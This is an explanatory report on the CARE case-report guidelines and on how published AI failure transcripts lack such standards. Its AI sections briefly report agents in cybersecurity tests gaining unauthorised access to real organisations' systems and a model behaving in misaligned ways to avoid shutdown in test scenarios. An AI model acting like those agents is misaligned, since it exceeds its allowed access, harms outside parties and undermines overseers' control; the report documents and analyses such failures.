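# Reporting standards for medical case reports and for published AI failure transcripts

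## What clinical case reports and AI failure transcripts are

A clinical case report is a published narrative of a medical problem in one or a few patients. Doctors write one when they meet something their colleagues may not know about, such as an illness nobody has described or a drug with an unexpected side effect. An AI failure transcript is a published record of an exchange or a task in which an AI system did something wrong or alarming. Readers of either document see one event that somebody else chose and wrote up, and have to decide how much to conclude from it.

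Since 2013, medicine has had an agreed list of what a clinical case report should contain, called the CARE guidelines (short for CAse REport). Several groups have proposed checklists for publishing AI failures, but none has been agreed on.

### What one patient can show

According to *The clinical case report* (Nissen and Wynn, 2014), a review of the arguments for and against the genre, a case report covers one or two patients and a case series usually covers three to ten. Nissen and Wynn rank detecting novelties as the main merit of case reports. A doctor cannot plan a study of something nobody has seen before, but a published description helps others recognise the next instance. Several such descriptions may suggest a hypothesis that researchers can test with comparative studies.

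Doctors sometimes have little evidence besides case reports. For example, researchers can't ethically let a tissue-damaging cancer drug leak out of a vein on purpose to compare remedies, so the guidance on treating such accidents is based on small observational studies, case reports and animal work. Case reports are also cheap and quick to publish, and medical teaching depends heavily on them.

The first published report of AIDS was CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), a short item in the US public health agency's weekly bulletin. It described five young gay men whom doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals had treated for a lung infection, Pneumocystis pneumonia. Two had died. In the United States this infection occurred almost exclusively in people with severely weakened immune systems, and these men had no evident reason for a weakened immune system. The agency's editors raised the possibility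 of "a cellular-immune dysfunction related to a common exposure" but did not identify the exposure. The case descriptions recorded that all five men had past or current infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus, and used inhalant drugs. Both were reasonable leads, and although neither turned out to be the cause, reporting them was right because nobody could tell in June 1981 which details would matter.

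The numbers and the cause came from other kinds of work. James Curran, who coordinated the CDC's task force on the outbreak, described the sequence in a 1996 note. The agency wrote a case definition and began counting, which soon established that the syndrome was new and that cases were rising fast. By the end of 1982, the pattern of who fell ill pointed strongly to an agent transmitted through sex and blood. Officials published prevention advice 21 months after the first five cases, before anyone had identified HIV.

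Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, is the other famous example. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that one in five women who had taken it in early pregnancy had borne a severely malformed child. At about the same time, as Jan Vandenbroucke recounts for the James Lind Library, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz compared the frequency of the defect among mothers who had used the drug with the frequency expected in the general population, a comparison that a single case lacks. CARE's *Case Reports*, a summary by the guideline's makers, lists thalidomide among the genre's milestones, but Nissen and Wynn point out that the manufacturer had announced the drug's withdrawal two weeks before McBride's letter was published.

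### What one patient cannot show

A case report cannot give a rate, because it records that something happened but not how many patients it could have happened to. A case also cannot establish a cause on its own. Some babies have malformations regardless of what their mothers took, so one malformed baby born after one prescription could be a coincidence.

In both fields, published cases are also a poor guide to unpublished ones, because people choose which to publish. Medical authors and journals favour successes. Nissen and Wynn cite one study in which only 5% of the case reports in *The Lancet* described a treatment failure, and another in which 99.1% of 435 dental case reports described a success. AI failure transcripts have the opposite bias, since people have little reason to post a run in which the model behaves normally.

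Reading about one unusual case can change which treatments doctors say they prefer. In *Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses*, Porschen, Hellenthal and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 63 doctors into two groups. One group read about a 16-year-old motorcyclist whose windpipe had torn away from the larynx. A breathing tube passed through the larynx had failed, but a mask seated above it had worked. Both groups then judged treatments in two similar scenarios, and the doctors who had read the report rated the tube lower and the mask higher. Doctors in their first five years of practice shifted most. The 15 most senior showed no detectable shift, but with so few doctors the study could easily have missed one. The comparison group read nothing, so the study cannot separate the effect of a case report from that of any other relevant text. The doctors were also judging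 imaginary patients.

### What a reporting guideline does

A reporting guideline lists the information that a type of paper must contain. *What is a reporting guideline?*, a page from the EQUATOR Network, which promotes such guidelines in health research, adds that developers must use an explicit method to create the list and explain how they did it. One such method is the Delphi process, in which experts vote on the items and receive feedback over repeated rounds until they agree.

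CARE, the guideline for clinical case reports, has 13 items, from the title to the patient's consent. A group of clinicians, researchers and journal editors developed it during 2011 and 2012, according to its explanation paper, *CARE guidelines for case reports* (2017). More than 400 journals endorse it, according to EQUATOR Network's *The CARE reporting guideline for writing clinical case report articles* (2013).

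According to the same guidance, reporting guidelines are "neither design nor quality appraisal tools". A reader can use CARE to check whether a report gives the dose of a drug, but not whether the dose was sensible. The same limit applies to the completeness score, which is the share of applicable checklist items that a published report contains. A frank report of bad treatment can score 100%, higher than a careless report of excellent treatment.

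### Who publishes AI failures

Some AI failure transcripts are screenshots of a chat. Others are logs of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Users post them on social media, researchers and companies publish transcripts from tests, and journalists retell them to a much larger audience.

Companies sometimes publish their own models' failures, and government researchers publish failures too. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that they had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during the company's cybersecurity tests. It found the three incidents by reviewing transcripts of 141,006 runs, each a test session in which a model works on a set task (Fortune, 2026). AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times that summer and found that in 10 of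 the runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model generates a reply one token at a time rather than looking it up. Tokens are words or pieces of words; for Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training. Software uses the weights to calculate probabilities for the next token from the text so far. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws.

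The result therefore depends on the model's weights, and so on its exact version. A product name such as ChatGPT does not identify the version, because the company can put a new model behind the same name. Developers who send requests through an API, an interface for software, can use a model identifier, the exact version string that the provider exposes, such as "claude-opus-4-20250514". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists both the short name "gpt-5" and the dated "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

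A model's reply also depends on its input text, which usually includes more than the user typed. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic uses one in its Claude website and phone apps, partly to supply the current date, and revises it regularly. Those revisions do not apply to the API, so two people can ask the same model the same question at the same time, one through the website and one through the API, under different instructions. The input also includes the earlier conversation, so a reply that looks unprovoked may have been provoked by earlier messages.

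System context is everything the model had besides the user's messages: the system prompt, memory saved from other chats, files, tools and the software that runs the model. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting someone looks the same whether the model went wrong or followed an instruction in the system prompt to play a rude character.

Chance also affects a model's output. Sampling settings control how the software draws tokens, and the term also covers related controls such as reasoning effort, which affects how much work the model does before it answers. The best-known setting is temperature. At a high temperature, the software picks less probable tokens more often. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so one would expect the same text every time.

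In practice, the text still varies at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

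The replies differed because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On an ordinary server, the order can change with the number of requests the machine is processing together, which depends on what other users are doing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts differ from that point on. When the researchers installed software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with this software. Customers of a commercial service cannot install it themselves.

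Queens is part of New York City, so the difference didn't matter here. But with an agent, one early token can determine which command it runs, and the rest of the run depends on that command.

### What surrounds a published transcript

A reader who sees only the log of an agent attacking a stranger's server cannot tell how often such failures occurred. The log might come from a test like AISI's, in which about one run in 12 went wrong, or from a review like Anthropic's, in which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It would be just as alarming either way. The tests were different, so the two rates are little help in judging which company's models are safer.

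In this report, an attempt is one run of a model that could have produced the reported failure, whether or not it did. The selection process is how someone picked the published example from all the available runs or reports. Published transcripts often include no information about the attempts or the selection process, and AI safety researchers disagree about how much a chosen example is worth without it.

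The conditions of a run can change its meaning as much as the count does. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explained that, in the AISI incident, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Without those details, a reader might have assumed that the agents had broken out of a sealed test environment. Of the 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 came from one of the seven models. What the agents did to real people remains serious, but it shows how agents behave with access and without filters, not whether they can escape.

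### Running the case again

A doctor cannot rerun a patient's illness, but anyone with access to the same model can often do something close to that with an AI failure. They can run the same text a hundred times and count the failures to get a rate. They can also delete one sentence from the system prompt and count again to start finding a cause. If the incident harmed outsiders, they would need a replica of the target, because rerunning the agent against the real one could repeat the harm.

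All this requires that the author has published enough to reconstruct the run and that outsiders can still use the model. They often lose access within a year or two. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists June 15, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4, thirteen months after the date in its identifier, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI is to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026 and GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. Models with public weights, such as the one in the Feynman test, remain available as long as somebody keeps a copy.

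Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and concedes that retiring models restricts research on them. For example, Claude Opus 4 engaged in what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" in fictional test scenarios that left it no other way to avoid being shut down. Now that the model has been retired, outside researchers can no longer check that finding through Anthropic's own API.

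## How to write a clinical case report under the CARE guidelines

Few doctors have formal training in writing case reports, according to *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports*, a 2013 editorial. Many write their first as junior doctors, with help from a senior colleague. CARE gives them a checklist to work from.

### Where the 13 items came from

*The CARE guidelines* (Gagnier, Kienle and colleagues, 2013) describes three phases of developing the checklist. The organisers first searched the literature and invited 28 people who had published on case reports or reporting guidelines. Twenty-seven accepted, and the organisers asked them by telephone what a case report must contain and why. In October 2012, 18 of them met for two days in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and drafted the recommendations. The whole group then reviewed the draft checklist twice. Gagnier and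 colleagues acknowledge that the items represent the participants' opinions, although the group referred to evidence where it existed.

Seven journals published the guideline simultaneously in 2013, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The CARE Guidelines*. *CARE 2013 Explanations and Elaborations*, by Riley, Barber and colleagues, gives reasons for each item and illustrates it with passages from published reports. It is the manuscript of the 2017 explanation paper, and most of the examples below come from it.

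The EQUATOR Network has since reworded the checklist with the help of CARE's authors. This version, 1.1, is "conceptually the same" as the original, according to EQUATOR Network's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so authors can use either. They may put the items in any order, but if they think one does not apply, they should explain why. The accompanying form, EQUATOR Network's *The CARE reporting checklist*, has a column for recording where each item appears or why it was left out, so readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

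### Title, keywords, abstract and introduction

The title (item 1) should contain the words "case report" and the main subject, so that people searching a database can find the report and see what kind of evidence it is. Riley and colleagues recommend as a model a title that names a heart transplant, the 13 hours the donor heart had gone without blood, and the solution that preserved it. A title such as "An unusual cause of chest pain" leaves out the diagnosis that a reader would search for.

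Under item 2, a case report should have two to five keywords, including "case report". Authors can take the others from MeSH, the standard vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine. The example in the explanation paper exceeds the limit, with eight keywords.

The abstract (item 3) covers what the case adds, the main symptoms and findings, the diagnosis, the treatment, the outcome and the lesson. It is usually 100 to 250 words long, and readers use it to decide whether to read on. Because space is short, writers often cut the doubts first. One model abstract describes a 17-year-old who developed a blocked vein in one eye while taking isotretinoin for acne. He also carried a gene variant that slightly raises the risk of blood clots. The abstract mentions the variant but calls it "probable" that the drug had greatly increased his risk, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one patient.

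In the introduction (item 4), the author briefly explains what doctors already knew and why this case is worth reading about. A report on "gamer's thrombosis" began with the known risk of blood clots after sitting still on long flights. It then noted that American gamers played for an average of 13 hours a week, and introduced a 31-year-old man with extensive clots after long PlayStation sessions. This lets the reader see how far the case extends existing knowledge. A full literature review belongs in the discussion, though authors sometimes put it in the introduction.

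### The patient and the examination

Item 5 covers the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and occupation, the main symptoms, and the medical, family and social history. Some of these details may become important only when other doctors report similar patients.

A 1993 report on a man with repeated blood clots shows how much a family history can add. He had his first clot at 19, stayed well for almost 20 years and then had at least one a year between 1980 and 1987. His brother, an uncle and an aunt had also had repeated clots. The researchers tested 19 members of the family and described a previously unrecognised inherited fault in the control of clotting. A history can also include advice the patient followed. In one case of bromide poisoning, doctors suspected that a chatbot's advice had contributed.

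Authors can also disclose too much. In the United States, they should leave out names, places, exact dates and other identifiers. Even then, a neighbour may recognise the patient from a rare disease combined with an unusual job.

Under item 6, the author reports the relevant findings of the physical examination, including normal ones. In one example, a girl of nearly three had a swollen, warm knee but no fever, no abnormal signs in the lungs and no enlarged lymph nodes. The cause was tuberculosis, and the normal findings show why a doctor might not have suspected it. If the report had left them out, readers could not have known whether those signs were absent or nobody had checked for them.

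### The timeline

The timeline (item 7) is a table or figure that puts the important events in order, from the relevant history through tests and treatments to follow-up. Gagnier and colleagues ask for specific dates and times, but US authors should omit admission and discharge dates, which are identifiers under the privacy rules. Authors can instead count from a fixed point, such as the first symptom or the day of admission, because readers need the intervals and seldom need the calendar dates.

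The order of events provides much of the evidence about cause. If a rash appeared before the first tablet, the tablet did not cause it. Ordinary case reports can obscure that order because they describe symptoms in one section and drugs in another, so the reader has to work out the sequence.

The explanation paper includes a good example under the heading of treatment. Emergency staff were trying to sedate a man whose schizoaffective disorder, a psychotic illness with mood symptoms, had relapsed after he took several recreational drugs. His doctors published a table of what they gave him and how he behaved. Its first eleven hours or so, without the doses, look like this:

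| Time | Drugs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 17:20 | None yet | Extremely aggressive on arrival |
| 17:26 to 18:05 | Ziprasidone, zuclopenthixol, benztropine and three doses of lorazepam | Staff able to take blood at 18:05 |
| 18:30 | Droperidol | Abusive and threatening |
| 22:30 to 23:00 | Ziprasidone and lorazepam | No entry |
| 01:00 | None | Sedated and quiet |
| 04:00 | Droperidol and lorazepam | Yelling and shaking the bed |

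The table's first entry for quiet behaviour comes nearly eight hours after he arrived, and three hours later he was yelling again. A sentence saying that he responded poorly to high doses would be true but much less useful to a doctor with a similar patient. The table also shows that nobody recorded his behaviour when he received the two drugs late in the evening, so readers cannot tell from it whether he needed them.

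### Diagnostic assessment

Item 8 has four parts: the tests, any obstacles to diagnosis, the reasoning, and the patient's outlook. Riley and colleagues call an accurate diagnosis "the essential element of a case report". A report with the wrong diagnosis describes a different disease from the one in its title.

Authors should give test results with dates and, where necessary, the normal range. A reader who learns only that a liver enzyme was "raised" cannot tell a trivial increase from a dangerous one.

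Obstacles to diagnosis can include money, language and earlier mistakes. In one case, a man diagnosed with muscular dystrophy did not seek another assessment for years because he understood that his condition had no treatment. Decades later, simple imaging revealed a fluid-filled cavity in his spinal cord, but by then his muscles had wasted irreversibly. The report doubts the original diagnosis but acknowledges that another muscle biopsy might be needed to exclude it. Readers need this kind of admission to judge the new diagnosis.

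The reasoning should include the diagnoses the doctors considered and rejected. Two patients in another example had long histories of fever and severe liver disease. Their doctors excluded infections, cancers, autoimmune and rheumatic diseases, and other disorders of the liver and bile ducts before genetic tests pointed to familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease. A reader who suspects one of the alternatives can see that the doctors considered it, but the account would be more persuasive if it also gave the test that excluded each one.

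Many authors omit this part or do it badly. *Drug induced pancreatitis*, a systematic review, examined 713 published cases in which doctors blamed a drug for an inflamed pancreas. Only two case reports had information on all ten of the other possible causes that the reviewers checked for. When a report doesn't mention gallstones, for instance, readers can't tell whether the doctors looked for them and found none or didn't look.

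The last part, prognosis, covers facts such as cancer stage. Readers need it to judge the treatment, because a useless treatment can look effective if the patient was likely to recover anyway.

### Treatment and follow-up

For item 9, the author describes each treatment in enough detail for another doctor to repeat it. For a drug, the author gives the generic name, dose, frequency and duration. Reports of harm should also give the manufacturer and brand. For a herbal product, the author gives the Latin species name, the part of the plant and the quantity. For exercise, the author gives the type, timing, frequency and intensity. Authors often omit such details. Gagnier and colleagues cite a study of four emergency-medicine journals in which more than half of 1,316 case reports lacked information about the main treatment.

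Authors should also explain why they changed a treatment. In one case report, a man's immune system was destroying his red blood cells. His doctors replaced his blood plasma on seven consecutive days, which slowed the destruction, but he still needed transfusions almost daily. They then switched to the drug rituximab because earlier reports had described anecdotal benefit. He received four weekly doses and improved markedly after the first two. Because the report includes the plasma treatment as well as the drug, readers can consider whether both contributed to his recovery.

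Follow-up (item 10) includes outcomes as judged by the doctor and the patient, later test results, how well the patient kept to the treatment, and any adverse events. Riley and colleagues want every report to state whether adverse events occurred, even if none did, and note that doctors often fail to document follow-up adequately. A report that ends when the patient leaves hospital may describe a treatment as successful when it failed a month later. A better report describes two young children with swelling of the cerebellum who each had a temporary drain to relieve the pressure on their brains. Their doctors followed one for two years and the other for one, and found no neurological deficits in either.

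How closely a patient followed treatment can affect the argument about what caused the symptoms. In one report, doctors suspected that quetiapine, an antipsychotic, was making patients eat in their sleep. One patient also had severe sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing), which can itself provoke sleepwalking. He used his breathing machine reliably and the sleepwalking and eating continued, so untreated apnoea was a weaker explanation. If he had not used the machine, the same symptoms would have been much weaker evidence that the drug was responsible.

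Authors should also report what did not improve. In one case report, a woman who followed an 11-week mindfulness programme had less stress, fewer migraines and lower blood pressure, which she measured with a home monitor. The report also included her weight, a long-standing problem, which had not changed. Including this result makes the account more credible, though it can't show that mindfulness lowered her blood pressure.

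### The rationale for conclusions

The discussion (item 11) covers the strengths and limitations of how the doctors managed the case, the relevant literature, the reasons for the conclusions and the main lesson. The reasons deserve the most care because CARE gives no method for deciding whether one thing caused another. Gagnier and colleagues emphasise that the guideline concerns the quality of information, independently of any judgement about causes. An author can therefore satisfy the item with a weak argument, but readers will be able to see that it is weak.

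A report on myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, does this well. The patient had grown weaker after taking a statin to lower his cholesterol, and he improved when he stopped. His doctors suspected the statin, partly because a different one had damaged his muscles before the disease began. They also considered severe infection and three complications of his myasthenia treatment, and gave clinical reasons for thinking these less likely.

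The doctors then considered other explanations. The disease might have progressed on its own. The improvement might have come from the drugs he was also receiving to suppress his immune system, and the doctors thought it probable that both these drugs and stopping the statin had helped. Because so many people take statins and so few reports describe this problem, they could not exclude coincidence. Readers learn about a possible side effect to watch for and how uncertain it is.

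The main lesson should be one that a single case can support. Riley and colleagues advise authors to mention that their results may not apply to patients in general. One of their examples describes an infant with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain is missing, who survived unusually long without life-sustaining treatment. Her doctors concluded that families and physicians should know of this rare possibility when they plan care. One case can support that lesson, but not a prediction of how long other such infants would live.

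### The patient's perspective and consent

After discussing at length whether to include the patient's own account, the group that drafted CARE decided to ask for one whenever possible (item 12). Patients can describe why they sought care, what changed and how the treatment affected their lives. A parent can speak for a young child. A patient can also be a co-author, but would then no longer be anonymous.

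A patient's account is most useful when it includes something the doctor might have missed or got wrong. In a report on chronic sinusitis and irritable bowel syndrome, the patient wrote that they had not followed an "Elimination Diet" as such but had avoided particular foods based on their test results, and that their sinus symptoms returned when they strayed too far from the diet. Both remarks help readers understand what the treatment was and whether it worked. Other parts of the statement, which name the clinic and report that all symptoms improved there, could have come from an advertisement. An author who asks the patient only for praise will get statements like these, which don't help readers.

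Consent (item 13) means consent to publication, which is separate from consent to treatment. According to Gagnier and colleagues, consent becomes informed when the patient or a relative reads the report and approves it, so a general form signed on admission would not be enough. If the patient cannot consent and the authors cannot find a relative, they should ask an institutional committee for permission. Authors may need additional consent for photographs and rare diseases, because readers may be able to identify the patient even without a name.

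Journals can be stricter than the CARE checklist. *BMJ Case Reports* will not send a report about a living patient for review without explicit consent from the patient or a guardian. If the patient has died and no relative has given signed consent, the journal requires the head of the medical team, the hospital or its lawyers to take responsibility for the statement that the authors made exhaustive attempts to reach the family.

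### What reports of drug reactions add

CARE has to suit every kind of illness, so specialists have written more detailed guidance for their own fields. Some extend CARE directly. *CARE-DN*, for example, adds items for dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, such as the structures the practitioner aimed at and the practitioner's training. Guidance on suspected drug reactions is older than CARE itself. Kelly, Arellano and colleagues (2007), in *Guidelines for Submitting Adverse Event Reports for Publication*, divide the information into three levels of importance. These are their main demands on the drug and its link to the reaction:

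| Subject | Required | Highly desirable | If relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Approximate dose and length of treatment | Exact dose, start and stop dates | Drug levels in blood or other fluids |
| Timing | Length of treatment before the reaction | Time from first and last dose to the reaction | Time from last dose to recovery |
| Other treatments | Whether they could have contributed | Description, including herbal and non-prescription products | Starting and stopping doses |
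| Cause | Evidence for a link, or its absence, including dechallenge and rechallenge | Competing explanations and biological plausibility | None for a single case |

Authors who omit a recommended piece of information should say whether it was unavailable or they chose not to report it. They should also report the case to the drug regulator and, if possible, print the report number, so that readers don't count the patient twice if the same case later appears in the regulator's publications.

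Dechallenge means stopping the suspected drug to see whether the reaction goes away, and rechallenge means giving it again to see whether the reaction returns. Each is called "positive" if the result points to the drug. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a positive rechallenge is among the strongest evidence of cause in drug safety. A positive dechallenge is weaker evidence, because some conditions come and go on their own. If doctors treat the reaction at the same time as they stop the drug, they cannot tell which helped.

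Kelly and colleagues illustrate their guidelines with an invented patient, a 75-year-old man who had taken a new painkiller for about four weeks. Two of his liver enzymes were ten times the upper limit of normal. A week after he stopped the drug, they had fallen to about five times the limit, and within a month they were normal. He kept taking all his other medicines throughout, so they were unlikely to be the cause. The example report describes a link with the drug as "plausible" and acknowledges that alcohol and paracetamol might have contributed. It states that no rechallenge was attempted but omits the reason, which the guidelines require. The reason was presumably the risk of injuring his liver again.

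Rechallenge is sometimes unplanned. In a 1976 report that Riley and colleagues reprint in part, a man with a recent heart attack and failing kidneys developed abnormal heart rhythms after his third dose of digoxin. His rhythm returned to normal just before the next dose and became abnormal again after it. The heart attack could also have disturbed his rhythm, but it less easily explains the second episode. Readers can still follow this argument because his doctors recorded the doses and the sequence of events.

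If a case report doesn't list the patient's other drugs, it can be impossible to tell whether a positive dechallenge (improvement after stopping the suspected drug) implicates that drug. *Correlation versus Causation*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine, examined 226 reports of liver and bile-duct reactions. Of these, 59 had no information about other medicines, and in at least 32 of the 59 the patient had improved after stopping treatment. The researchers could draw no firm conclusion from those 32 because the patients might have been taking several painkillers and stopped them all at the same time.

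Rechallenge is the closest medicine comes to rerunning a case. In the pancreatitis review, the illness returned in 182 of 190 rechallenges, but this 96% rate doesn't show how often doctors are right when they blame a drug. Most authors had not tried a rechallenge, many because they thought it unethical to risk a life-threatening illness, and a case in which the patient took the drug again without trouble is less publishable.

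### What surgical reports add

For surgical cases, the EQUATOR Network tells authors to use a separate checklist, SCARE (Surgical CAse REport), instead of CARE. It dates from 2016 and covers surgical details, including the patient's position, the make and model of any device, any departure from the plan, and the surgeon's experience with the procedure, since an operation may go differently for a beginner than for an expert. SCARE also requires consent for both the operation and publication.

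Kerwan, Al-Jabir and colleagues (2025), in *Revised Surgical CAse REport (SCARE) Guideline*, added a section on AI. They asked 49 experts to rate the proposed items in a single Delphi round, and 46 replied. An item passed if at least 70% rated it 7 or higher on a nine-point scale and fewer than 15% rated it 3 or lower. After an opening question about whether the authors used any AI, the six new items ask for:

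- **5a, purpose:** why the authors used AI, at which stage of the work, and confirmation that they take responsibility for the content it affected
- **5b, tool and configuration:** the vendor, model and version, the date of use, settings such as temperature, and whether the tool ran locally or through an API
- **5c, data:** what kinds of data the authors entered, and confirmation that they had removed patients' identities
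- **5d, oversight:** who checked the output and how, and whether the authors edited or discarded any of it
- **5e, bias and ethics:** steps to detect and reduce bias, and any financial ties to AI vendors
- **5f, reproducibility:** the exact prompts or code, with logs where possible

The item on reproducibility received 34 of the 46 votes (74%), the fewest of any item, while the items on purpose and oversight received 42 each. Kerwan and colleagues used generative AI to polish the language of their own article, and they present the article as an example of the new disclosure. Their statement explains why they used AI and how they checked its output, but it omits the tool's name, its version and the prompts, which items 5b and 5f would require.

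The article is also inconsistent about what the section covers. The checklist refers to AI used "in the research and manuscript development". The discussion describes the items as focused on AI in patient care and leaves AI in writing largely to a future update. According to an explanatory note, authors should complete the section in both situations. A surgeon who relied on an algorithm to read a scan would therefore have to disclose it by answering questions that mostly suit a writing assistant.

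On either reading, the six items cover AI as a tool, not AI failures. The version, temperature and exact prompts would be just as useful in a report of a chatbot failure. But SCARE has no item on what the AI did wrong, how many times the authors ran it or how they chose the output they describe.

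## Whether reporting checklists make clinical case reports more complete

When CARE appeared in 2013, its supporters promised research into its effect on case reports, in *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports*. Taheri, Adibi and colleagues (2024) counted 14 studies that had scored a total of 2,902 case reports, in *Quality of Case Reports and Adherence to the CARE (CAse REport) Guidelines*, the protocol for a review of that research. Such studies leave little doubt that authors omit many of the items on the CARE checklist, but it is harder to tell whether they would omit more without it.

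### How researchers calculate a completeness score

Two people usually read each case report and mark every checklist item as reported or not. CARE's 13 items divide into about 30 sub-items, which the raters mark separately.

Suppose that a checklist has 31 of these smaller items. A report covers 20 and omits six that it should have covered. The other five do not apply, such as the reason for changing a treatment that never changed. As a share of the applicable items, the score should be 20 ÷ 26, or 77%, but researchers treat the five inapplicable items in different ways:

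| Treatment of the five inapplicable items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20 ÷ 26 | 77% |
| Count them as missing | 20 ÷ 31 | 65% |
| Count them as reported | 25 ÷ 31 | 81% |

Studies have handled inapplicable checklist items in three ways. Youssef, Tomson and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of the Preferred Reporting Items for Case Reports in Endodontics*, left them out. Scaffidi, Gimpaya and colleagues (2021), in *Completeness of reporting for COVID-19 case reports, January to April 2020*, divided by the full number of items, which in effect counts inapplicable ones as missing. Yang, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Adherence of unpublished case reports to the Case Report (CARE) guidelines*, counted them as reported.

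Researchers also differ in how they score items that a report covers only in part. Yang and colleagues gave these no credit, while Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The quality of reporting in case reports of permanent neonatal diabetes mellitus*, gave them half credit. A report that covered every item in part would score 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

Two people applying the same rules can rate the same report differently. In Calvache, Vera-Montoya and colleagues (2020), *Completeness of reporting of case reports in high-impact medical journals*, the two raters agreed on 77% of their judgements on average. After allowing for chance, their agreement was poor or fair on 18 of the 31 items. The researchers used the more favourable assessment, whereas Scaffidi and colleagues averaged their two raters' scores.

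### What authors leave out

Calvache and colleagues scored 114 reports from the second half of 2017, published in *BMJ Case Reports*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Scaffidi and colleagues scored 196 reports of single COVID-19 patients, published in 114 journals during the first four months of 2020. The mean score for the COVID-19 reports was 54%, and none included every checklist item. Some were letters or imaging reports, which have less room for detail.

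In *Quality assessment of case reports in high‐impact urology journals using SCARE guideline*, Moradi, Moghimian and colleagues (2021) applied the 34 items of the surgical checklist to 100 urology reports. The mean score was 49%, and individual reports ranged from 21% to 79%. Jia and colleagues scored 105 reports on a rare form of diabetes in newborns and found a median of 28 out of 46 points.

This is how often the reports in each study included some of the items:

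| Item | Calvache and colleagues | Scaffidi and colleagues | Moradi and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case report" in title | 21% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Timeline | 30% | 41% | 53% | 56% |
| Obstacles to diagnosis | 68% | 13% | 5% | 3% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 81% | 76% | 25% | 23% |
| Adverse events | 84% | 22% | 34% | Not scored separately |
| Patient's perspective | 17% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
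| Consent | 84% | 33% | 33% | 46% |

Authors omit the patient's perspective more than almost anything else. A doctor has to go back to the patient and ask for it. Moradi and colleagues suggest that authors and reviewers are also unfamiliar with the idea of including it, and journals seldom mention it in their instructions for authors.

Other omissions are less serious than they look. Only 3% of the urology reports met the item on keywords. Most had three to five keywords but lacked the phrase "case report", which SCARE recommends including.

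Authors may also avoid items that could make their work look worse. Of the manuscripts Yang and colleagues examined, 64% lacked an adequate discussion of strengths and limitations. The researchers suspect that authors were trying to win favourable comments from editors and reviewers. Only 2% of the urology reports described the experience of whoever performed the procedure.

The large differences between columns probably reflect differences in scoring as well as in the reports. CARE asks for a timeline in a table or figure, but SCARE accepts any data that let readers work out the order of events. In *The Current Status of Quality of Reporting in Acupuncture Treatment Case Reports*, 83% of 93 reports from Korea met the timeline item, compared with 30% in the leading journals, but this gap doesn't by itself show that the acupuncture reports were much better at recording when events happened.

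### Whether endorsement makes the difference

In a fairer test, Calvache and colleagues used the same raters and rules to score case reports from journals that mention CARE in their instructions to authors and from journals that do not. The median report scored 77% in the endorsing journals and 65% in the others, a difference of four items out of 31. The study's headline figure of 81% is higher than both because it is a median across items, not reports. Two of the researchers, Douglas Altman and David Moher, had helped write CARE.

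The endorsing journals were *BMJ Case Reports*, which supplied 73 of their 90 reports, and *JAMA*. *BMJ Case Reports* scored higher than each of the other three journals. But the researchers detected no difference between *JAMA* and *The Lancet* or *The New England Journal of Medicine*, neither of which endorsed CARE. They could have missed a modest effect, because the samples from those three journals were small, at 17, 5 and 19 reports. Even so, the 12-point gap mostly reflects the difference between *BMJ Case Reports* and the other journals. *BMJ Case Reports* publishes only case reports, and its editors may be stricter about them for reasons unrelated to CARE.

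Journals that specialise in case reports do not necessarily publish complete ones. In the urology study, mean completeness was 45% in the journal that published only case reports and 52% in the journals that also published other articles. None of these journals endorsed either checklist.

Scaffidi and colleagues made a similar comparison across many more journals and found no benefit. Reports averaged 52% in endorsing journals and 56% in others, a difference that could easily be chance. Authors and editors were working in a hurry at the start of a pandemic, so the result may not apply at other times. But if endorsement reliably added 12 points, some of that gain should have been visible among 196 reports. Calvache and colleagues also cite a 2014 systematic review of other reporting guidelines, which found too little evidence to tell whether endorsement was related to completeness.

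### Before and after a checklist

Another approach is to compare reports from before and after a guideline was published. Of the diabetes reports, 54 dated from 2013 or earlier and 51 from later years. The median score was 27 out of 46 for the earlier reports and 28 for the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the later authors may never have seen CARE, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using it.

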